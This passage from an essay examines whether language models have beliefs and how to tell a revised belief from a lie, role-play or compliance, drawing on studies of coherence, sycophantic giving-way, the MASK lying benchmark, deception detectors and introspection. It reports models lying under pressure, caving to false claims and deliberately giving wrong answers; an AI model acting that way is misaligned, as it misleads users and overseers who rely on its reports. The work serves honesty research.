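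Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models' outputs mean anything, go further. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of those kinds.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must help determine what she said. They argue that this applies to unambiguous words too, because a string of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it to the conventions of one of them. The speaker's intentions needn't be conscious or even expressible in words.

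They support the second premise by pointing out that training only teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which. The model assigns "bat" the same numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. A similar network could process coded sequences of amino acids, and nothing in it would reflect the difference. They say that if the model has implicit intentions at all, it intends only to predict tokens.

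The claim about "bat" is true only where the word enters the network, since later layers use the context. The "rabbit" plan is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. They could reply that the plan was to produce a token, not to mention an animal. The existence of a plan doesn't settle this, because we would also need to know what the representation is about.

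Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the first premise as it stands. In their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model might similarly inherit meanings from its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark.

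If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the Great Wall exchange contains no contradiction, because neither statement means anything. For the same reason, "I never believed it" isn't true either. They accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs, so the only remaining conflict is between two claims that the reader took from the text.

It is awkward to say that a model's words are nobody's. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reports that many of the more striking phrases in his conversations with models did not appear in a Google search at the time. He says that if these words are not the models' own, it is unclear whose they are.

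Fictionalism, a gentler proposal, treats talk about a chatbot's beliefs as useful make-believe. Fictionalists think we learn from chatbots the way we learn from fiction. Someone can learn about Victorian London from the Sherlock Holmes stories, and talk about what Holmes believes, without thinking that he existed. On this view, a conflict between a chatbot's statements is like a continuity error. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one book and in his leg in another, and there is no fact about where the bullet really hit him. Similarly, the user can decide which of the model's statements makes for a better story, and ask an astronomer for the facts about the Wall.

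This proposal explains why people talk so readily about chatbots' beliefs. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know why the model gave the wrong answer, because the explanation for that mistake lies outside the story, as it does for Conan Doyle's.

### Two defences of ascribing beliefs

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street reply to two strategies for debunking claims about models' minds. One is to show that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down when the situation changes. The other is to explain the behaviour's origin, for instance in training to predict text, in a way that makes a mind seem unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues think both strategies are powerful but neither rules out mental states altogether. They would let everyday practice count in favour of attributing undemanding states such as belief,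 unless there is evidence against it, and urge more caution about consciousness.

This case-by-case approach fits the evidence from the guessing game. If a model names a new number after every turn, we have good reason to deny that it had chosen one, but no reason to deny that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend full ascription in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, for example that a model answered a question or made a suggestion, and refuse to explain these away on the grounds that it is just predicting words. They then argue that if the model answers questions, it knows things, and if it knows things, it has beliefs. They don't think its errors count against this, since people make errors too.

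Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say that the model only produced something that looks like an answer. But even if Cappelen and Dever are right that models have beliefs, we still have to work out which ones. The model's answer about the Wall was false, so it can't have expressed knowledge, but the model might have either made a sincere mistake or said something it disbelieved.

### When adding believers explains a conflict

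Attributing conflicting statements to different believers explains the conflict only if we have independent evidence of where one believer ends and the next begins, and if the division helps us predict something else. Otherwise, we could remove any contradiction this way, including a person's. A change of model meets both conditions, because the service's logs record it and the new model will probably answer other questions differently too. So does a jailbreak that changes the model's replies on dozens of unrelated subjects. In the Great Wall exchange, the model, its instructions and its manner all stay the same, so saying that one believer accepted the myth and a different one later denied it only restates that the answer changed.

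The guessing game has the same problem. It is simpler to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hadn't chosen a number than to say that it hosted a new believer, with its own number, after every turn.

Adding believers also changes what the later report means. When the user asks "Did you really believe that?", she is asking about whatever gave the first answer. If a new believer replies "I never believed that", this may be true of the new believer, but it doesn't answer her question. It should say "That wasn't me", and she could then ask for evidence.

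### Counting believers in the four cases

Nothing in the pressured answer suggests that the believer has changed. The weights, the virtual instance and the thread are all the same, and an assistant that becomes more eager to please has at most drifted. So if it believed at first that the capital was Canberra, its later denial that it believed this is false. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs will say that it believed neither answer, and that the user's irritation made "Sydney" more likely. But if the model names Canberra every time we delete the user's complaints, even someone with this view has to accept that it stores this information, and an interpretivist would say that storing it is much of what believing it amounts to.

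One believer with incomplete information is enough to explain the case of **the two names**. The number of believers would matter if a company ran two conversations with the same model, one with the files on Okafor and one with the files on Mensah. If threads or virtual instances are believers, the model in the Okafor conversation can truthfully say that it never believed Mensah approved the payment, whatever was concluded in the other conversation. If the weights are the believer, a single subject believed the conclusions of both conversations but had no way to combine them. Treating the thread or instance as the believer works better here because it lets us predict which information the model will use in each conversation.

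If a developer typed the inserted answer, none of the candidates wrote it, so authorship gives no reason to think any of them believed it. The answer is part of the thread, but Chalmers requires a believer to produce its own replies. The choice of candidate matters if one model wrote the answer and believed it, and a second model then took over the conversation. The second model's claim "I never believed that" is then false if "I" refers to the thread, but may be true if it refers to the new virtual instance. The instance is the better choice if we want to know what the second model believed. But a user who wants to know whether the service lied to her needs to know what the first model believed, and she can't learn that from the second model's denial.

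In the **role-play** case, Darwin's belief in the aether is part of the assistant's performance, just as the Queen's opinions are part of Roberta's performance. If the assistant rejected the aether throughout, it is right to say that it never believed in it. We should count Darwin as a separate believer only if he persists after the role-play ends, for example if the user moves on but the model keeps defending the aether and answers her other questions as a Victorian would. A fictionalist will reply that the assistant is a character too, so its beliefs are as fictional as Darwin's. But the fictionalist still needs to distinguish the two, because a student can rely on what the assistant says about the aether but not on what Darwin says.

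## Whether a model's answers hold together

An interpretivist who says that a model believed the Great Wall myth is predicting how it would have answered other questions at the time. Several studies have tested how well a single belief accounts for many of a model's answers, and whether that belief persists when the conversation changes.

### Working out a credence from decisions

We can learn more about how confident someone is from a series of decisions than from a single yes or no. Suppose an agent that acts on p will gain a fixed amount if p is true and lose a fixed amount if p is false. If its credence in p is c, acting is worth on average

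c × gain − (1 − c) × loss.

This is positive when c is greater than loss / (loss + gain), so an agent that wants the best average result will act only when c is above that threshold.

For example, suppose a model is offered three bets that a parcel will arrive on Friday.

| Points won if it arrives | Points lost if it doesn't | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 | Accepts |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Accepts |
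| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | Declines |

The model's credence must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If it later says it had been 95% sure, that report conflicts with its decision to decline the last bet, which at 95% would have gained 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 7 = 2.5 points on average. If the model had instead accepted the last bet and declined the first, no credence would explain its choices.

The calculation assumes that the model is trying to win points and isn't unusually cautious. A very cautious agent might decline the last bet even if it was 95% sure. An investigator could check for such caution by offering the model similar bets on things it is plainly certain of.

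### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether real models' decisions fit together in this way. They gave nine models three kinds of cases, 500 of each. In the first, the model read a profile of an American patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would score higher on average.

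For each case, they asked the model 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these used four probability thresholds, each worded in three ways. For example, a threshold of 20% could appear as an instruction to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, as a bet that wins four points or loses one, or as a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

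Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, they fitted the equation

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to that particular question. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is 0.25, and acts about 90% of the time when z is 0.5.

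If the rules were flexible enough, a single number could encode any behaviour, so the test needs some restrictions to rule anything out. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. They also assumed that once z is fixed, one answer gives no further information about another, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common.

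They fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Their concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, which means that for two cases the model answered differently, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Smolin and Wilder set no pass mark for these scores. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

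In a harder test, they predicted decisions in a format or subject they had left out when fitting the equations. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the format and the subject were new. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. Making z a pair of numbers or using more flexible equations didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

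For the best models, the answer to "How probable is this?" alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports trusting a capable model's report of its current confidence, at least when the model has no reason to misstate it.

Weaker models often contradicted themselves in a more regular way. Many needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet. Suppose such a model reports that an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that wins two points or loses one. By the formula above, it should accept at anything over 33%. But if it refuses every such bet below 70%, we can still predict what it will do from its degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. This is a reason to check how a model usually bets before concluding that it misreported its confidence.

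The study has some limits. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read all 16 of the model's answers, which left just 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. All the decisions were one-off choices about a single unknown, and none put the model under pressure to change its answer.

### Would a risk calculator pass?

A simple program that estimated each patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold would make perfectly coherent decisions about kidney disease. But most people wouldn't say it believed anything about the patients. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

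On his blog, Wilder agrees that being predictable isn't enough for having beliefs. Like Dennett, he measures a believer against a rational agent, because without a standard like this we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. The calculator meets the standard, but only for one question about one kind of patient. The best models met it for patients, liars in a party game and survey experiments, and nobody had written a separate program for each. An interpretivist can say that the calculator has a very thin belief, like McCarthy's thermostat, and that the models have much more substantial ones.

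Coherence can also be a matter of logic. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a test in which researchers first check that a model accepts A and accepts that A implies B, then ask it about B. The model is incoherent if it rejects B. Newer or larger models didn't always do better. Claude 1.2, the oldest Claude model in the study, was more accurate and coherent than all the others. According to the study, coherence on quiz questions might not carry over to other settings.

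### The same model with different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether one model can have different beliefs in different conversations about the same case. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each subject, five separate times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

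The model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped to predict its decisions after different reasoning, but answers that followed the same reasoning as those decisions usually predicted them better. So the model tends towards a certain belief about each case, but a particular instance of it can end up with a different belief.

An investigator may restart a model to find out what it believed earlier. If she restarts it from the user's question, the model will reason afresh and may reach a different conclusion from the original instance. If the original answer came after written reasoning, she should keep that reasoning and ask her new questions after it. For a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", this may make little difference, because the model will probably reach the same answer whatever it writes first.

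### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model that rejects an earlier answer often gives a reason for having said it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models' stated reasons match the pattern in their choices. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model had to name its choice and the attribute that mattered most.

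From 400 training problems on each subject, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

logit(probability of choosing A) = β₀ + sum of (weight × difference between A and B).

They then multiplied each weight by the difference in a new problem, and counted the attribute that contributed most towards the predicted choice as the one that drove it. Here is an invented example, with β₀ set to zero.

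| Attribute | Weight | A's rating minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safety | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.5, so the model should choose drug A about 92% of the time. Safety drives this choice, although the model usually gives more weight to efficacy.

These equations correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named matched the one the equations identified only 61% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy. Some of these matches could be due to chance. No more than three attributes can favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would match at least a third of the time whenever the equations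 predicted its choice correctly.

The reasons weren't arbitrary, however. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of their answers. Some of the mismatches may also be reasonable. In the example above, the answer "efficacy" would count as wrong, but it might have meant that efficacy is the factor the model weighs most in a drug.

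Freedman and Toni also had each model rate how decisive the four attributes were in a new conversation, without asking it to choose. The attribute it rated most decisive matched the one the equations identified 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the model gave with its choice. So a model that had just made a choice was no better at identifying what drove it than one that had only read the problem. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the models may only have been giving plausible reasons.

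### Giving way in an argument

A belief can fit with a model's other answers at the start of a conversation and still not last. People keep some beliefs even when they lose an argument about them. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the belief that one has hands, which nobody gives up just because they can't refute a sceptic. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models protect any of their beliefs in this way.

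They chose five claims that many other beliefs depend on: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They distinguish how central a belief is from how certain someone is of it. Someone can be certain of what she ate for breakfast although almost nothing else depends on it. The claim about Madrid was the least central of the five.

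In each conversation, a user asserted the opposite of one of these claims. After the model rejected this, the user kept pressing it to agree, without offering evidence about the claim itself. Some of the pressure was personal, appealing to friendship or trust, and some was philosophical, questioning whether a system trained on text can know anything. The user also used the model's own concessions against it and criticised its way of arguing.

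The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. They didn't count answers in which the model admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the true claim, or answers it presented as hypothetical.

| | Models available in October 2025 | Models available in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini |
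| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| DeepSeek | Chat and Reasoner (V2) | Chat and Reasoner (V3) |
| What it took | Personal pressure was enough for all eight | Some resisted this and gave way only to philosophical pressure or criticism of how they argued |

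All 16 models gave way at some point. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones pointed out the flaw in the user's reasoning, or held their position even when this meant refusing to continue. They were most vulnerable after conceding a general point about knowledge, which the user then applied to the claim in question. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as matters for debate, defending them only until they ran out of replies. No model that gave way said that it couldn't answer the argument but still believed the claim.

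These results don't establish how easily the models give way. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of the five. They didn't test people, or compare the five claims with trivial ones, so a model might still be harder to talk out of 2 + 2 = 4 than out of most facts. Their account of the procedure is also inconsistent about whether the conversations stop when the model gives way or continue for 20 turns regardless.

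It is also unclear whether any of the models changed their beliefs. Some of the user's messages asked for a plain statement with no caveats, so a model that was only following instructions would have left out the caveats that showed it was conceding to the user. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described the horizon as a boundary and the sun as a lamp moving across a ceiling. This suggests that it did more than repeat the user's words, but anyone asked to imagine a flat Earth could write the same thing.

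A model that suspends judgement is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a model concedes that it can't be certain the Moon landings happened, and then says that it never really believed they did. The concession doesn't support that report, since people believe many things they aren't certain of. The model has applied a stricter standard to its old answer, but this doesn't change what it believed when it gave that answer.

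### How answers change as a conversation grows

Models may also fail to keep a belief when nobody is arguing with them. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context gets longer. In most tests of this kind, a model that is bad at the task will also look inconsistent. Tsujimura and colleagues avoided this by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so the test measures only whether the model stays consistent with its choice.

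Tsujimura and colleagues found that making models larger did not by itself make them more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. However, the models with this extra training also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that keeping a belief and looking consistent are not necessarily linked. The guessing game that Luo and colleagues ran supports this conclusion, since one model's public answers never contradicted each other even though it named a different secret number every turn.

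This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more coherent. Capability depends on more than size, and Smolin and Wilder compared answers to separate questions about one case, not answers before and after a change in the conversation. A model could do well on their test and still change its answers over a long exchange.

How readily a model gives way also tells us more if we compare it across questions. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that doesn't depend on how stubborn a model is overall:

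P(gives way | high confidence) ≤ P(gives way | low confidence).

Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 99 out of 100 new conversations but gives a particular date for an obscure treaty in only 55. By this standard, it should give way on Canberra no more often than on the treaty. If it gives way equally often on both, we can't infer anything about its confidence from its giving way. If it gives way more often on Canberra, something other than doubt is causing the difference, perhaps the user's insistence.

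### Using neutral questions as a baseline

To identify a lie, we need to compare what a model says with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking about the same fact in two settings. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example because the truth would embarrass the organisation it works for. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally. Ren and colleagues treat the neutral answer as the model's belief if it is consistent across these prompts.

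They ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the answers disagree, or the model doesn't know, they record the model as having no belief and don't count what it says under pressure as a lie. They judge the model's accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth, and its honesty by comparing its statement with its belief.

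One of their examples is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so the true answer is yes.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, consistently | No | Accurate belief, lie |
| No, consistently | No | Mistaken belief, honest |
| No, consistently | Yes | Mistaken belief, lie, although the statement is true |
| Sometimes yes, sometimes no | No | No belief, so not a lie |

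Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so there were more cases in which they could have lied. Models trained with more computing power also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. All of these models are old now, but the finding that a model can be knowledgeable without being honest doesn't depend on which model ranks first.

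The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's statements by asking whether it had lied, in a question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the model remembered lying, because it could have given the same answers by judging afresh whether its earlier statement was true. The neutral questions had already shown what it would say about that.

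Ren and colleagues include an intention to mislead in their definition of a lie, but they don't measure it separately. Instead, they rely on writing situations in which a false statement would mislead somebody. They leave out obvious fiction. They also leave out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believes.

### When the context changes the belief

A neutral answer is useful only if the model still has the same belief under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that we can't always assume this. In one experiment, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to give up this identity without convincing evidence or prompts designed to get around its training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first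 instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. Under MASK's method, we would compare Gemini's claim to be Qwen with a neutral answer from another conversation and call the claim a lie.

With MASK's own prompts, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to role-play. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows that some classified documents may not be secure, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini replied as if it were writing a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring him that the documents were safe. When the researchers told it after such prompts that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini. When asked directly, most of the models they tested judged MASK's situations much less plausible than real users' instructions, although the question itself may have made them suspicious. In cases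 like this, the neutral answer may correctly show what the model believes, but the statement under pressure may be fiction and not a lie.

The objection is strongest for beliefs about the model's own situation. A model has little evidence about what it is beyond its training and its instructions, so it can reasonably believe an instruction that says it is Qwen. It has a great deal of evidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and an irritated user insisting otherwise adds almost no evidence against that. But models may not weigh the evidence this sensibly. In the experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a single false claim from the user shifted Gemma's internal states towards the false answer.

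We should start with the model's answer to a neutral question, then check whether that answer still describes its belief. An investigator can copy the conversation just after the disputed statement and tell the copy that the pressure is over, without giving it any new information about the disputed fact. If the copy goes back to the neutral answer, that is evidence that the model's belief never changed. If it keeps the new answer, as Gemini did with its identity, the neutral answer may no longer describe what the model believes.

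In the pressured case, the model named Canberra before the user complained, so it gave that answer in a setting like the neutral one. Its answers to neutral questions are therefore good evidence about what it believed at first, even if they are poor evidence about what it believed after it agreed on Sydney.

### Telling a revised belief from a lie, a role or compliance

A model may replace one answer with another for at least four reasons: it revised its belief, lied, played a role, or went along with the user. The table shows what we would expect in each case. The last column assumes that the model had a belief in the first place.

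| Explanation | When the pressure or the role ends | Related questions and decisions | If the model later says "I never believed that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised belief | It keeps the new answer | They follow the new answer | False of the old answer |
| Lie | It goes back to its earlier answer once it has no reason to deceive | They follow its real belief wherever this wouldn't expose the lie | True of the lie |
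| Role | It goes back as soon as the user clearly steps outside the role | They follow the character's view inside the role and the model's own view outside it | True of what it said in character |
| Compliance | It goes back once the user stops wanting the new answer | They mostly follow the old answer, unless the user has asked for those to change too | True of what it said to comply |

What caused a model to change its answer is a useful clue to whether it revised its belief. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some new information should change what a model believes and some should not. An investigator can separate the effect of an atlas entry from that of anger by sending the model a polite message and an angry one, each with and without the entry. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, so a model that responds only to anger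 might still have revised its belief, and the investigator has to look at what it does next to find out.

Sturgeon and colleagues asked follow-up questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believed its earlier claim or had only stated it. A second model then classified each reply as consistent with the belief, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. Such questions are better at ruling out a belief than at confirming one. Suppose a model agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the user then asks which city Australia's parliament meets in. "Canberra" would suggest that the model had only said what the user wanted to hear. "Sydney" is harder to interpret, because a model playing a character or keeping up a lie could also give that answer to stay consistent.

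A lie, unlike mere compliance, is meant to make the listener believe something false. The user in the pressured answer already thinks the capital is Sydney, so agreeing with her hardly looks like an attempt to deceive her about Australia, though the model might be trying to deceive her about its own opinion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point about a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned that whining gets the door opened, and isn't trying to make her believe anything. We could likewise tell the model that the user will look up the answer in a minute. A lie would then be pointless, but a model that is only complying would have no reason to stop agreeing.

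Another sign is whether the model tries to hide what it is doing. The same researchers describe a test in which a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help him do harm, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then added an explanation showing that it was trying to frustrate him. Without the explanation, the wrong letter would look like a lie. Since a liar wouldn't immediately reveal the lie, Gemma was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction, though it may also have meant to deceive him and failed to hide it.

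Interrupting a role with a real question, as the student did with Darwin, doesn't always work. Gemini's behaviour as Qwen shows that this fails when a model doesn't think it is playing a role. If it still says it is Qwen after every reasonable invitation to stop, it is more accurate to say that it has a false belief about itself than that it is still acting.

In a text-only conversation, all of these tests depend on more text, and there are few actions to compare with what the model says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions also requires some knowledge of what the agent wants. We can usually assume that animals want food or safety, but we often don't know what a model wants. Having the model book a hotel near the Australian parliament gives us more evidence, but if it chooses one in Sydney, it may have been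 persuaded, or it may be complying in its actions as well as its words. The investigator could then have it plan the same trip for someone else who has never mentioned Sydney and only wants to arrive at the right place.

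## Whether a later self-report tracks the earlier state

Suppose a model says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and later says that it never believed this. The later report may be correct merely by luck. It gives us reason to revise what we thought the model believed only if it is about the system that gave the first answer and depends on the state that system was in at the time.

### Two conditions on self-reports

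In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst sets out general requirements of this kind. Under her Reference Condition, a first-person report is about the system producing it only if "I" refers to that system. Under her Causation Condition, a report is evidence for a state only if the state helped produce it. A recording of someone saying it is raining has the same content as a live report, but we can't learn anything about today's weather from it, because today's weather didn't help produce it.

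The Causation Condition requires that, given the same prompt, the report would have been different if the state had been different. It does not require the report to be accurate. A model that disowns every error users point out does not meet the condition.

Both conditions are harder to meet for a report about the past. "I" has to refer to both the system that gave the first answer and the one now speaking, and these may differ if the service changed models in between. The earlier state also has to influence the report even though several other messages have arrived since, each of which could influence the report too.

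Šekrst proposes checking whether a report stays the same when an investigator rewords the question without changing its meaning, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer. For the Great Wall exchange, the investigator could make three copies of the conversation and ask "Did you believe that?" in the first, "You believed that, didn't you?" in the second, and "You never really believed that, did you?" in the third. If the answer changes with the slant of the question, it is a poor guide to what the model believed.

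### Where models' self-descriptions come from

Šekrst used statements about consciousness as her example and traced them through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published copies from many points in training. She tested 34 pretraining copies of one Pythia model and 32 of one OLMo 2 model, plus three OLMo 2 models from successive stages of post-training, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted how often certain phrases occur in the training text. The table gives some of these counts per billion tokens.

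| Phrase | The Pile (Pythia's pretraining text) | Dolma (close to OLMo 2's pretraining text) | Sample dialogues for post-training | Ranked answers for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2 did not learn the standard denial from pretraining, although she had expected it to because Dolma includes conversations with chatbots. She measured how the model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have", given a choice of six words. At the end of pretraining, it gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.001. After training on the sample dialogues, it gave each of them about 0.24. Pretraining had taught the model to write about machines that describe themselves, and post-training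 made it respond as one. The base model did sometimes write as an AI, but 74% of these cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

Training on ranked answers lowered the rate at which OLMo 2 answered yes to direct questions about its inner life from 25% to 12%. But when Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines, its claims to be conscious rose over the later stages of training, from 3 in 25 trials after training on sample dialogues to 19 in 25 for the finished model.

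The chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, affected the model's self-reports more than the wording of the question did. When Šekrst removed these markers, the finished model described itself as an AI in 5% of its continuations, down from 34%, and answered yes to direct questions about its inner life 32% of the time, up from 8%. Much of what the model says about itself therefore depends on whether the format indicates that an assistant is speaking.

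Šekrst concludes that if we dismiss a model's claim to be conscious because developers trained it to talk that way, we have to dismiss its trained denial for the same reason. The argument also applies to reports about past beliefs. A user who regards "I never believed it" as a stock reply can't treat "Yes, I'm afraid I did believe it" as a confession unless she has evidence that only one of them depends on the earlier state. Šekrst's method would also work for phrases such as "I was mistaken", which she didn't count.

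Her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have, and she says her results don't settle anything about larger ones. Tracing where a sentence came from also doesn't prove that no inner state contributes to it. People learn to talk about their feelings from other people, and we trust them because we have separate evidence that what they say varies with what they feel. For instance, their reports of pain vary with the strength of the stimulus. Tracing a denial to training doesn't prove that it is insincere either, because training could instil a belief along with the sentence that expresses it. That would fit the probe readings that mostly agreed with models' denials of sentience.

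### Planting a concept in the network

Researchers can test the Causation Condition directly by changing a model's internal state, leaving the text alone, and seeing whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models. To get a pattern for the concept of bread, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then added this pattern, v, to the activations in one layer while the model was doing something else:

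new activations = old activations + α × v.

The number α sets how strongly he planted the concept.

Lindsey told the model that he might plant a thought in this way and asked whether it noticed one. He counted a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly, because a model that had already written about bread might infer from its own words that someone had planted the idea. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When he planted nothing, none of the standard models reported a planted thought in 100 trials. Planting a concept also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

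Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's reply, but the model did not report detecting it. Opus 4.1 is now more than a year old, so the success rate may not hold for current models.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" three times out of four, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something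 is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. A model that reported on its past beliefs in this way might notice that something had been odd about its first answer but make up what it had believed.

They also found that planted concepts can produce false reports. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They still think it was detecting something, because it reported planted thoughts more often than this at the same setting. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that another model had a planted thought as to say that it had one itself.

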